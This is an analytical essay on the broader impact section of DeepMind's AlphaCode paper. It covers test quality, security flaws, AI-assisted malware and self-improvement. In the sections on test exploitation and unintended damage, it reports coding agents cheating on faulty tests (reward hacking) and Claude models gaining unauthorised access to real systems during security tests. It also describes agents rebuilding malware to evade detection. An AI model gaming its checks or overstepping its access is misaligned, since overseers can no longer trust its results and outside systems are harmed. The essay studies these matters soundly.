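# The Broader Impact Section of DeepMind's AlphaCode Paper (2022)

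## What AlphaCode was and what its authors said about its impact

AlphaCode was an artificial intelligence system that wrote computer programs for coding contests. DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced it in February 2022. Section 8 of the preprint describing the system, titled "Broader impact", discusses the good and the harm that such systems might do. In fewer than a thousand words, it covers misuse, bias, security, energy, intellectual property, programmers' jobs and AI systems that improve themselves, mostly in a few sentences each. Most of the discussion is about code generation models in general, which are neural networks that write computer programs, typically from a description in ordinary language. The section mentions AlphaCode itself only occasionally.

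### How AlphaCode solved contest problems

A contest problem is a written description of a task with a few example tests, which are sample inputs and the outputs a correct program should produce. Entrants have a few hours to solve several problems. The organisers run each submission on a larger set of hidden tests and accept it only if it passes.

For AlphaCode, DeepMind first trained a language model on more than 715 gigabytes of source code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. It then trained the model further on CodeContests, a dataset with 13,328 training problems and correct and incorrect solutions by human contestants. All of this material appeared online before the problems the team used to test the system.

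For each problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million candidate programs, half in Python and half in C++. It ran them on the example tests and discarded those that failed, about 99% of the total. Thousands of programs could still remain, many of which did the same thing with different code. A second model generated extra test inputs, and the system grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs on them. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten submissions. The authors argue that the largest group was the best place to start because correct programs tend to behave alike and so end up together, while programs can be wrong in many different ways.

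The team simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten contests that the website Codeforces ran in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. Its average rank was in the top 54.3%, close to the median entrant. The share of entrants who did better than AlphaCode ranged from about 21% in its best contest to about 74% in its worst. On a separate validation set, the system solved 21.0% of problems with a thousand samples per problem and 34.2% with a million.

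Yujia Li, who led the AlphaCode project, told the technology news site GeekWire that top programmers solve more than 90% of such problems with a single submission. AI systems have improved since 2022, and as of late 2026 they outscore the best human contestants. An OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that another system scored 535.4 out of 600 at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, against 498.27 for the top human.

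### What the impact section contains

"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" opens its broader impact section with the hope that good code generation models will benefit society, and lists computer science education, developer tools and easier access to programming as possible benefits. It then acknowledges that these models might also enable harmful applications, and that wanting to do good "is not itself a mitigation against harm".

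According to subsection 8.1, "Applications", the work has few direct uses outside competitive programming, and the other uses the subsection describes all need further research. A model might suggest longer stretches of code to programmers or make existing code run faster. Later, developers might leave the details to a model, much as most of them stopped writing assembly language, which closely mirrors a processor's instructions. A model might also suggest more efficient or more idiomatic programs to learners, or explain in plain terms what complicated code does. In the most ambitious case, people with no knowledge of coding could create software by describing what they want.

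The same subsection ends with harmful uses. Criminals could generate new versions of malware that security software fails to recognise, and tools that make developers more productive would also help people who write malicious code. A model trained on contest problems could also help people cheat in competitions or technical interviews. Of these harms, cheating was the one AlphaCode came closest to making possible in 2022. People had something to gain from it, because companies recruit through programming contests and often set similar problems when they hire software engineers, according to DeepMind's public announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022).

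Subsection 8.2, "Potential risks and benefits", has eight headings. The table lists them in order, each beside the closest heading in OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, the code generation model it described in 2021.

| Heading in 8.2 | What AlphaCode's authors claim | Nearest Codex heading |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can read and analyse generated code, so it is easier to trust than a neural network | None |
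| Generalisation | Code that passes enough tests is more likely to work on unfamiliar inputs too | None |
| Bias, fairness, and representation | Models can reproduce stereotypes from their training data, along with its bugs and outdated habits | Bias and representation |
| Security | Models can write exploitable code, and they can help both attackers and defenders | Security implications |
| Environmental impact | Training and sampling take a great deal of computing, but the finished program usually runs cheaply | Environmental impacts |
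| Intellectual property | The law on training data is unsettled for some systems, and the question of credit remains even with permissive licences | Legal implications |
| Automation | Demand for programmers could fall, though earlier tools moved them to higher-level work | Economic and labor market impacts |
| Advanced AI risks | Systems could come to write and improve themselves | None |

The first two entries describe benefits. Most of the others include both a risk and a point that offsets it, such as the point under "Environmental impact" that finished programs take little compute to run. "Advanced AI risks" is the shortest entry, at two sentences, and includes nothing to offset the danger.

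The impact section reports no experiments, and its only measurement is a rough figure for the computing that training and sampling required. It leaves out two relevant results from elsewhere in the paper. The authors compared AlphaCode's solutions with its training data and found no evidence that it copied important parts of earlier programs, which is relevant to intellectual property. They also checked by hand how often the tests in several datasets accept incorrect programs, which is relevant to generalisation.

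The AlphaCode paper also sets out no plan against misuse. It mentions two precautions: DeepMind filtered its training code by licence, and Google buys renewable energy to match what its data centres consume. Neither would hinder someone who wanted to write malware. This is the most noticeable gap in the text, given its opening concession about good intentions.

### Comparison with the Codex hazard analysis

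The Codex paper, which the AlphaCode paper cites several times, offered a fuller example. Its hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the system could cause harm, also has eight headings. Five match headings in Section 8.2, and the other three are over-reliance, misalignment and risk mitigation.

Over-reliance means accepting code that looks right but does something other than what the user intended. The Codex paper describes novices as especially at risk and predicts that the problem will become harder to guard against as models improve, because people check a usually reliable tool less carefully. The AlphaCode paper has no corresponding warning, although it presents generated code as easier to trust and looks forward to beginners using it.

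The Codex paper calls a model misaligned if it can do what the user wants but does something else. As evidence, the paper reports an experiment in which Codex tended to write worse code than it could when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap grew with the size of the model. The paper's explanation is that training had taught Codex to continue text in the most likely way, and buggy code is likely to follow buggy code.

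AlphaCode's training dealt with a version of this problem, though the paper does not present it as a safety matter. CodeContests contains many wrong solutions. The team labelled each solution as correct or incorrect during training, and always asked for a correct one when generating programs. They also trained the model to predict these labels. With both additions, a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode went from solving 6.8% of validation problems to solving 10.6%, at a thousand samples per problem. This result concerns contest scores and does not show how the model would respond to a user's own faulty code, but a section on misalignment could still have discussed it as a concrete example.

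Under risk mitigation, "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the paper that introduced Codex, recommends careful documentation, well-designed interfaces, code review and filters on the model's output. For a model that customers use over the internet, it adds checks on users, restrictions on certain uses, monitoring, and limits on how much anyone can request. These suggestions are brief and come with little evidence of how well they work, but they are specific enough for a reader to adopt or criticise.

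Some headings appear only in the AlphaCode paper, partly because the two teams had different purposes. OpenAI's team deliberately concentrated on risks, believing that most people would see the benefits without help, so it had less reason to write about interpretability or generalisation. It did consider more capable systems under misalignment, warning that a powerful model trained on users' approval might write harmful code that looks good even on careful inspection. The AlphaCode paper raises concerns about how quickly self-improving systems might advance, but does not discuss what such systems would be trying to do.

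### Versions and release

DeepMind published its announcement on 2 February 2022 and the preprint on 8 February. It made minor changes to the announcement when *Science* published the peer-reviewed article on 8 December. In the announcement, DeepMind repeats the hope that code generation will make programmers more productive and open the field to people who do not write code, but mentions none of the harms.

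In the preprint, the impact section is in the main text, just before the conclusion. In *Science* it probably moved to the supplementary text, a separate document, judging by how the article numbers its references. If so, someone who read only the article would have missed most or all of the discussion.

DeepMind released the CodeContests dataset on GitHub and set up a website where visitors could look through AlphaCode's solutions. On 9 December the team added a snapshot of data from its experiments, openly available as *AlphaCode data materials* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022). DeepMind did not release the model itself. *Programming Is Hard* (Becker, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues, 2022), written for computing teachers, describes AlphaCode as not available "as an API or otherwise". (An API lets other people's software use a system.) The AlphaCode paper has no model card, the short document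 in which developers state what a model is for and where it should not be used. Its only remark on intended use is that the work has few direct applications outside contests.

One partial defense of the impact section is that an unreleased research system needs less analysis than a product. Nobody outside DeepMind could rely too heavily on AlphaCode or ask it for malware, and DeepMind offered no service whose requests it could limit. Codex, by contrast, powered GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant. Keeping AlphaCode private also protected against direct misuse better than any safeguard on OpenAI's list.

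Because AlphaCode was not released, the lack of a monitoring plan is easy to excuse. It is harder to see why non-release would justify leaving out over-reliance and misalignment, which concern what happens once people use such models at all. The AlphaCode paper discusses code generation models in general and the tools that might follow, and those tools would have users. Publication also spread the method and the dataset, which other developers could build on without access to the model. OpenAI's team, moreover, based its analysis on the research models in its paper and largely left aside the commercial versions, because it hoped to encourage "a norm of performing detailed impact analysis" in major research projects.

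### Reception

Early commentary focused on AlphaCode's capabilities. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, said in DeepMind's announcement that the results had exceeded expectations, because even simple contest problems often require entrants to invent an algorithm as well as implement it. In a commentary for *Science*, which GeekWire quoted, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist J. Zico Kolter said he was most surprised that the system had no built-in knowledge of how computer code is structured.

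GeekWire asked Li whether DeepMind had any qualms about what it was creating. Li answered that AI's effect on society depends on how people deploy and use it, and that DeepMind does not release technology before it has considered the consequences and reduced the risks. Li was stating company policy and did not address any of the specific dangers in the impact section. Still, the answer is consistent with how DeepMind handled the model, and it is closer to a position on mitigation than anything in Section 8.

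In the same article, Sam Skjonsberg, an engineer at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, praised the team for publishing its dataset and energy requirements, and urged the makers of ChatGPT to do the same. He also said that contest results don't measure how easy the code is to understand. That is a fair objection to the first heading in 8.2, because a contest judge rewards any program that works, however hard it is to read.

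Among academics, Becker and colleagues repeated the suggestion that models could show learners more efficient or idiomatic ways to write a program, and counted it among the opportunities for teaching. But they said they knew of no study of the style of AI-generated code, so the suggestion was still a guess in 2022. AlphaCode's own results could not settle it because they measured whether programs passed tests.

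## Whether generated code is easier to trust than a neural network

Both safety benefits at the start of Section 8.2 depend on a code generation model producing a program, which people can read and test before they use it. Li and colleagues leave some steps of each argument unstated.

Under "Interpretability", the argument is roughly this:

1. It is hard to understand why a neural network behaves as it does.
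2. People can read the code that a model writes and analyse it with established methods.
3. So a generated program is easier to trust than a neural network that does the same job.

The paper gives the example that it is usually easier to prove a sorting algorithm correct than to prove that a network will sort numbers correctly in all cases. A programmer can show, for instance, that after each pass through a loop the processed part of the list is in order, and this reasoning covers lists of any length. With a network, the programmer has only a large set of numerical weights to reason about. Li and colleagues add that people can examine generated code for bias and understand its decisions.

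The argument under "Generalisation" is about testing:

1. A program that passes enough tests will probably also pass tests of a different kind.
2. Neural networks often lack this reliability across all possible inputs.
3. So generated programs could be more dependable in unfamiliar conditions.

This is plausible because a program often applies the same few rules to every input. A loop that sorts ten numbers correctly will usually sort ten thousand.

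Both conclusions compare a program with a network that performs the same task. They do not show that generated code is as trustworthy as a competent programmer's code, which is often what people would otherwise use. They also hold only if someone checks the code and the tests are good enough.

### How many wrong programs pass the tests

The AlphaCode team measured how good its tests were. For each of several datasets, it randomly chose 50 problems whose tests a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode had passed, and checked one passing program per problem by hand. The table converts the team's percentages into counts. APPS and HumanEval are older sets of programming problems.

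| Dataset | Average tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Wrong, out of 50 accepted | Wrong or too slow, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 15 | Mostly no time limits |
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 30 | 35 |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 31 | 44 |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 23 |

With an average of 12.4 tests per problem, 62% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. With 203.7 tests, 4% were. This supports the generalisation argument, since almost all the programs that passed the more thorough tests had the right logic. But only 27 of the 50 programs accepted with the larger test set were both correct and fast enough for the contest's limits, up from 6 with the smaller one.

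The number of wrong programs fell from 31 to 2 partly because of the extra tests and partly because the team dropped thinly tested problems. They kept only problems with at least five hidden or generated tests that produced at least two different outputs, since a program that always printed "YES" might otherwise have passed. The sample is also small, so two errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

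The slow programs matter for generalisation because a program can work on small inputs and still take far too long on large ones. So many of them probably passed because of how the team obtained its tests. Codeforces does not display test cases in full when they are longer than about 400 characters, so the dataset lacked many of the large ones. The researchers created new tests by slightly changing existing inputs, such as by raising or lowering a number or swapping characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. This method produces many variations on short inputs, which test a program's logic well but its speed poorly. The problem did not affect AlphaCode's contest ranking, because Codeforces ran those submissions on its own tests.

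### Why heavy sampling needs stronger tests

HumanEval had the fewest tests per problem, but a lower false positive rate than APPS or the original CodeContests. Its problems are easier, and the team sampled only 200 programs for each. Both differences matter, as a short calculation shows. Let *p* be the share of a model's programs that are correct, and *f* the chance that a wrong program passes the tests. If correct programs always pass, the chance that a passing program is correct is:

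P(correct | passes) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

In an invented example, a model writes a million programs for a hard problem, and one in a thousand is correct (*p* = 0.001). If wrong programs pass the tests 0.9% of the time (*f* = 0.009), about 9,000 wrong programs pass alongside the 1,000 correct ones. A passing program then has only a 10% chance of being correct. With much stricter tests (*f* = 0.00001), about ten wrong programs pass, and the chance rises to 99%.

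The number of samples does not appear in the formula, but it determines which problems get any passing programs. With the weaker tests, a model that wrote only ten programs would have about a one in ten chance of producing at least one that passed, so the problem would usually count as unsolved. If it wrote a million, thousands would pass. If the model cannot solve the problem, *p* is zero and every passing program is wrong. Heavy sampling therefore adds apparent solutions to the problems that are hardest for the model, where passing the tests is the weakest evidence that a program is correct.

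AlphaCode's results show that passing one or two example tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. Its models found at least one program that passed the example tests on about 90% of problems, but the best version solved only about a third of validation problems. Some of the gap may come from correct programs that the system generated but did not submit. The impact section refers to "a sufficient number of tests" without mentioning that the number depends on how hard the problem is and how many candidates the system tries.

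### Models that exploit the tests

The calculation above assumes that wrong programs pass the tests only by accident. But a model that can see the tests can write code just to pass them, which raises *f* towards one. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. AlphaCode had little opportunity to do this because it never saw the hidden tests, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that it exploited weaknesses in the structure of the problems. Newer coding agents, which work through a task in steps and can use tools, can often read the tests.

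Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. Agents could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions prohibited. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number who cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

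The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The percentages show that a passing result can depend on what an agent believes the graders will accept. They don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task contained a test that honest code could not pass. The generalisation argument depends on programs passing because they solve the problem, which is less safe to assume for agents that can see the tests than it was for AlphaCode.

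### Whether anyone reads the code

Reading the code could catch both lucky and deliberate false positives. The Codex paper warned about code that only looks right and asked that qualified people review a model's output before running it. Later evidence suggests that such errors are hard to spot. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of code changes by AI assistants in public projects, describes many of the problems the assistants introduced as small and easy to overlook in review. Some of the code looked correct on its own but did not fit the code around it.

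Reviewers also have more to read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose management had ordered a large increase in output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before anyone adds them to the shared code, grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that reviewers approved without comment stayed near 50%. Automated AI review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

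The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss many defects. For example, nobody would undo a change because of a vulnerability that hasn't been found.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 survey responses. Among those who answered the question, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools dealt with the minor problems first. But developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. This doesn't show that the tools fail to help, since people with the most to review may also be the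 most likely to use them. Newman and colleagues also describe how much practice now varies. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while the Debian project requires human review of every pull request.

A defender of the interpretability argument can reply that software could do some of the checking. In formal verification, software checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. Such a proof covers every input, and the checking stays reliable as the amount of code grows. If a model wrote the proof along with the program, a person would mainly have to read the specification. A specification for sorting numbers is short, because it only has to say that the output contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. The specification for a payroll system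 could be very long, and the people who wrote it could easily leave something out.

Automated review without proof can also work well. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the agents' code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good evidence for the interpretability argument, because the cheating was visible in the code even though the faulty test had accepted it. However, the reviewer only had to catch one kind of cheating in fairly small programs. Cheating also spread despite the review, with 59 of 172 agents cheating after they saw a teammate's cheat, even though the record marked nearly all of those cheats as rejected.

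### Vulnerabilities from old code and planted code

Security is a hard case for the generalisation argument, because attackers look for the inputs that the tests missed. Li and colleagues write that models can reproduce accidental vulnerabilities from outdated code, or deliberate ones that attackers planted in the training data. They cite *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), whose experiment covers only the accidental kind.

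Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which used Codex. They wrote 89 incomplete programs, most of them based on a public list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and asked Copilot to finish them. They designed each one so that a simple, working answer could contain a particular weakness. For example, a shopping-list program might ask how many items the user wants and reserve that much memory without checking that the number is reasonable. Copilot produced 1,689 programs that the researchers could analyse. They searched each for the relevant weakness with CodeQL, a tool that scans source code, or by hand where CodeQL could not, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

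The researchers chose situations where mistakes were likely, so the figure does not mean that 40% of Copilot's everyday output was vulnerable. They also looked for only one weakness in each program and did not check whether the programs worked. Their explanation, that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the safest, resembles the Codex paper's account of buggy code.

Newer models write much better code, but security has improved less. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), a test of coding agents on realistic tasks, reports that more than 70% of their working solutions had exploitable vulnerabilities. Like Pearce and colleagues, the security company Veracode asks models to complete functions that they could write safely or unsafely. In its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models introduced a known flaw in 45% of tasks. Veracode's summer 2026 report, *Assessing the Security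 of Using LLMs for Coding*, gives an average security pass rate of 56%, which had barely changed since the series began, though GPT-5.5 reached 68%. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six leading models on 450 tasks, from single functions to whole applications. Their code usually worked but was rarely secure.

Researchers find lower rates of security flaws when they examine published code than when they test models on tasks chosen for their risks. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. Python had the highest rate, with at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. This figure is a better guide to ordinary code than Veracode's, although automatic scans miss some flaws and people may have corrected the files before publishing them.

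The gap between working and secure code also makes review more expensive. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code on 87.2% of tasks and secure code on 37.4%. Each verified secure fix cost about $10 to generate, but the whole run created roughly $7,800 worth of human review, because nobody could tell which fixes were secure without reading them all. Haynes writes for Endor Labs, which, like Veracode, sells security products and so has an interest in the problem. Training may narrow the gap. *SecureVibe* (2026) attributes insecure code largely to agents that do not plan or test for unstated security needs. Training agents to do so improved both their security and their general coding.

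An attacker could also plant vulnerabilities by publishing subtly flawed code where AI developers are likely to collect it, hoping that a model will learn to reproduce the flaw. The Codex paper cites earlier research suggesting that attackers could corrupt training data in this way, and advises developers to treat public code as untrusted. AlphaCode was also trained on public code. Its developers filtered the code by licence and removed duplicates, very large files and files with very long lines. Removing duplicates would make it harder to plant many identical copies of a file, but none of these filters detects vulnerabilities.

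### Cultural assumptions and outdated code

Li and colleagues also warn that programs can contain assumptions about names, addresses or time that exclude some users. A form might require both a first name and a surname from someone who has only one name, or a postcode from someone whose country has none. A calendar might treat every day as 24 hours long, which is wrong when the clocks change. For this point, the paper cites essays by programmers from 2010 to 2017, before code generation models were common. The essays describe habits in human code, which a model could learn.

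Recent research deals mostly with a related problem, social bias in programs that make decisions about people. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that generated code consistently reflected biases about ethnicity, age, region, gender, education and employment status. The review supports the general warning but does not measure how often models write forms that reject valid names or addresses.

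Being able to read the code helps more with one of these kinds of bias than the other. A reviewer can see the line that lowers a job applicant's score because of their region. But if a program fails to allow for people with only one name, there may be no suspicious line. A reviewer who also assumes that everyone has at least two names will probably miss the problem, as will any tests they write.

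According to the impact section, under the same heading, models may use outdated APIs to connect to other software. The predicted results are slower and less secure programs, and possibly less uptake of new libraries (packages of reusable code). A footnote acknowledges that people who copy old code have the same problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier work in which models used deprecated interfaces, which a library's developers advise against using, 25% to 38% of the time across eight Python libraries.

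Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, linked outdated choices to security risks. They gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and recorded which library versions the models named. These versions typically dated from 9 to 31 months before the end of the model's training data. When a model named versions for a task, at least one had a known vulnerability 37% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the vulnerability was public before the model's training data ended. Asking the models to choose safe versions did not help much, but supplying approved versions did. The models' code could therefore be otherwise sound and still expose its users to known attacks, and a reviewer would notice this only by checking the version numbers.

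The evidence on new libraries is more mixed. *A Study of LLMs’ Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2026) reports that models often chose the popular library NumPy when the task did not need it. For projects where speed mattered and another language would have been better, they used Python 58% of the time and never chose Rust, a newer and faster language. Microsoft (2026) describes a case in which an agent considered a new tool, could not confirm that it existed, and went back to the established one.

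On the other side, *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by coding agents and found that they used a wide range of libraries. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a library the project didn't already use, so in most cases the project's existing choices probably mattered more than the agent's preferences. The programmer Simon Willison also found that agents worked well with tools too new or too private to be in their training data, because they could learn from examples in the project and test their own work. He treats which tools models recommend as a separate question. New libraries are therefore most likely to lose out when someone starts a project and lets the model choose.

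## Misuse by people, and systems that improve themselves

The impact section also warns that people could deliberately misuse code generation models. Malware authors could use them to become more productive and disguise their programs, and contestants and job applicants could use them to cheat.

### How changing the code can hide malware

Security software often recognises a malicious file by its fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. The software checks files on a customer's computer against a security company's database of fingerprints from known malware. This is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, but even a trivial change to a file gives it a new fingerprint. Companies therefore also look for signatures, distinctive stretches of code that survive small changes.

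Polymorphic malware changes its code from copy to copy but keeps doing the same thing, so a signature from one copy may not match the next. It is decades older than code generation models, but the Codex paper explains that these models might improve it because they can easily answer one request with many different programs for the same task. AlphaCode produced many different programs for each contest problem.

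AlphaCode groups programs by their behaviour, and security software can respond in a similar way by running a suspicious file in an isolated environment and watching what it does. Rewriting the code does not disguise that behaviour. Li and colleagues limit their claim to security software that relies on fingerprints. The Codex paper adds that variety sometimes helps defenders. If every computer ran a slightly different version of a program, an attack designed for one version might fail on the others.

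### What researchers had tested by 2022

The AlphaCode paper supports its claim about productivity by citing the Codex paper and a DeepMind survey of the dangers of language models, Weidinger and colleagues' *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). The survey distinguishes observed risks from anticipated ones and lists malware from coding tools as anticipated. It predicts that such tools will need less and less human help to write simple working programs. But its example, polymorphic malware, comes from a remark in the Codex paper, so both citations trace back to OpenAI.

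OpenAI's team had tested Codex and found it poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could write some of the components. It was worse than basic scanning tools at finding vulnerabilities, and no better than ordinary language models at writing deceptive emails. The team also monitored online forums, where people were enthusiastic about coding models but did not mention using them for malware. It concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", except possibly for polymorphic malware, but expected more powerful models to do so.

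The AlphaCode paper cites Codex for the danger but leaves out this finding. DeepMind could have run similar tests on AlphaCode, though it would probably have found little, because AlphaCode learned to write short programs that read some input and print an answer. The median solution in its dataset was 606 characters long. Still, even a negative result would have given later developers a baseline for their own models.

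### AI-assisted malware since 2025

Later reports support the productivity claim. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that attackers were becoming more productive at developing malware. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity. About two thirds had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. That figure includes only people Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how common such misuse is.

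In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) argues that AI can be dangerous just by making attackers more productive, even if it can't outwit every defence. His main example is phishing, where an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or money. A convincing message takes hours of research on the victim, so criminals save the effort for valuable targets. If a model can do the research for almost nothing, nearly everyone becomes worth attacking. Carlini expects the same to apply to other kinds of attack.

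Evidence for the claim about changing code came later. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware its analysts had seen use a language model while running. One program was designed to rewrite its own code repeatedly using Google's Gemini model, probably to avoid signature detection. It was unfinished and could not yet compromise a victim's device. By May 2026, Google's analysts were reporting that AI had sped up the development of polymorphic malware, although much of this work was still experimental. They also linked two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations to suspected Russian groups. Both hid their malicious code among large amounts of harmless AI-written code.

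The clearest case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Publishing a new signature used to slow attackers down because they had to rework their malware by hand. According to Anthropic, "AI has inverted the cost back onto defenders", which is very close to what Li and colleagues predicted. However, Anthropic says attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory", and it chose the cases in the report because they were unusual.

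Attackers have also begun to automate more than writing code. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a Google report from November 2026 on a system that looked for flaws in popular web applications, wrote attacks on them and launched those attacks without human involvement. Google's analysts had not seen this before. They note that such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

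### Whether defenders gain as much

Li and colleagues are right that defenders benefit as well. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which fixes them. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. In the final of a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held that year, AI systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real ones.

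However, a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. The automated system that Markovic describes took advantage of this by comparing applications before and after their developers announced a fix. If AI shortens the time between a fix and the first attack, organisations that update slowly could be worse off even as the software becomes safer.

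Markovic reports Google figures showing that disclosed vulnerabilities and exploits (working attacks on them) nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attacks on flaws that had no fix yet rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. These totals don't show how much of the rise AI caused, and more disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding more flaws. Defenders also have to sort through many AI-written attempted exploits that do not work.

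### Cheating in contests and job interviews

AlphaCode would have been of limited use to a cheat in 2022, because it performed like a median contestant and nobody outside DeepMind could run it. AI systems now outscore the best humans, so cheating is much more tempting. In September 2024, Codeforces banned contestants from using AI to solve problems, but still let them use it to translate problem statements or complete minor pieces of code. The rule is hard to enforce in online contests, where people work unsupervised. Comparing submissions can expose contestants who copy from each other, but a model can write a different solution for each person who asks.

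Some employers want to see applicants work without help. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person round of interviews. Others have changed the test. The technology news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that Meta planned to let some applicants use an AI assistant in coding interviews because its engineers would have one at work. Li and colleagues call the advantage "unfair", which assumes that the rules forbid AI. The complaint no longer applies if an employer lets every applicant use it, though the interview then measures a different skill.

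### Damage without a malicious user

The impact section does not consider coding agents that cause damage nobody intended. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. A fourth case followed in September. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The models also ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

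In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. The incidents show that controls on malicious users would not cover every danger. Because the testers had asked for an attack, the incidents do not suggest that agents break into systems during ordinary programming.

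### The missing steps in the argument about self-improvement

In the last entry of Section 8.2, Li and colleagues write that coding ability could lead to systems that repeatedly rewrite and improve themselves, which could bring rapid advances. Readers on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, were pleased that the paper acknowledged this but wanted to know how it had affected DeepMind's views, which the paper does not explain. When another reader asked whether AI could now build itself, someone replied that AlphaCode was a long way from being able to modify code like its own.

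The argument behind the entry needs at least four premises:

1. Models can write useful code.
2. AI development depends partly on code.
3. Better models therefore speed up that development, which leads to better models.
4. Each gain makes the next one at least as easy to achieve.

The first three premises produce a feedback loop, but the loop could fade out. Suppose that each round of improvement brings a gain *r* times as large as the one before. If the first gain is *g*, the total after *n* rounds is:

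total = g × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), or n × g when r = 1

The table gives totals for some invented values of *r*, as multiples of the first gain.

| Size of each gain relative to the last (*r*) | Total after ten rounds | Total if the rounds never stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 26 | No limit |

If each gain is half the one before, the total approaches twice the first gain. If each is 1.2 times the one before, ten rounds give about 26 times the first gain, and the total keeps growing faster. Whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends on the fourth premise. Even if that premise is false, there could still be plenty to worry about, because if each gain is 0.9 times the one before, the total approaches ten times the first gain.

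The word "rapidly" in the paper depends on a further assumption about how long each round takes. Ten rounds of two years each would take twenty years, whatever the value of *r*. If the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, all the rounds together would take less than two years. Real rounds could not keep halving in length, because training a model and running experiments take time.

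### The evidence for and against

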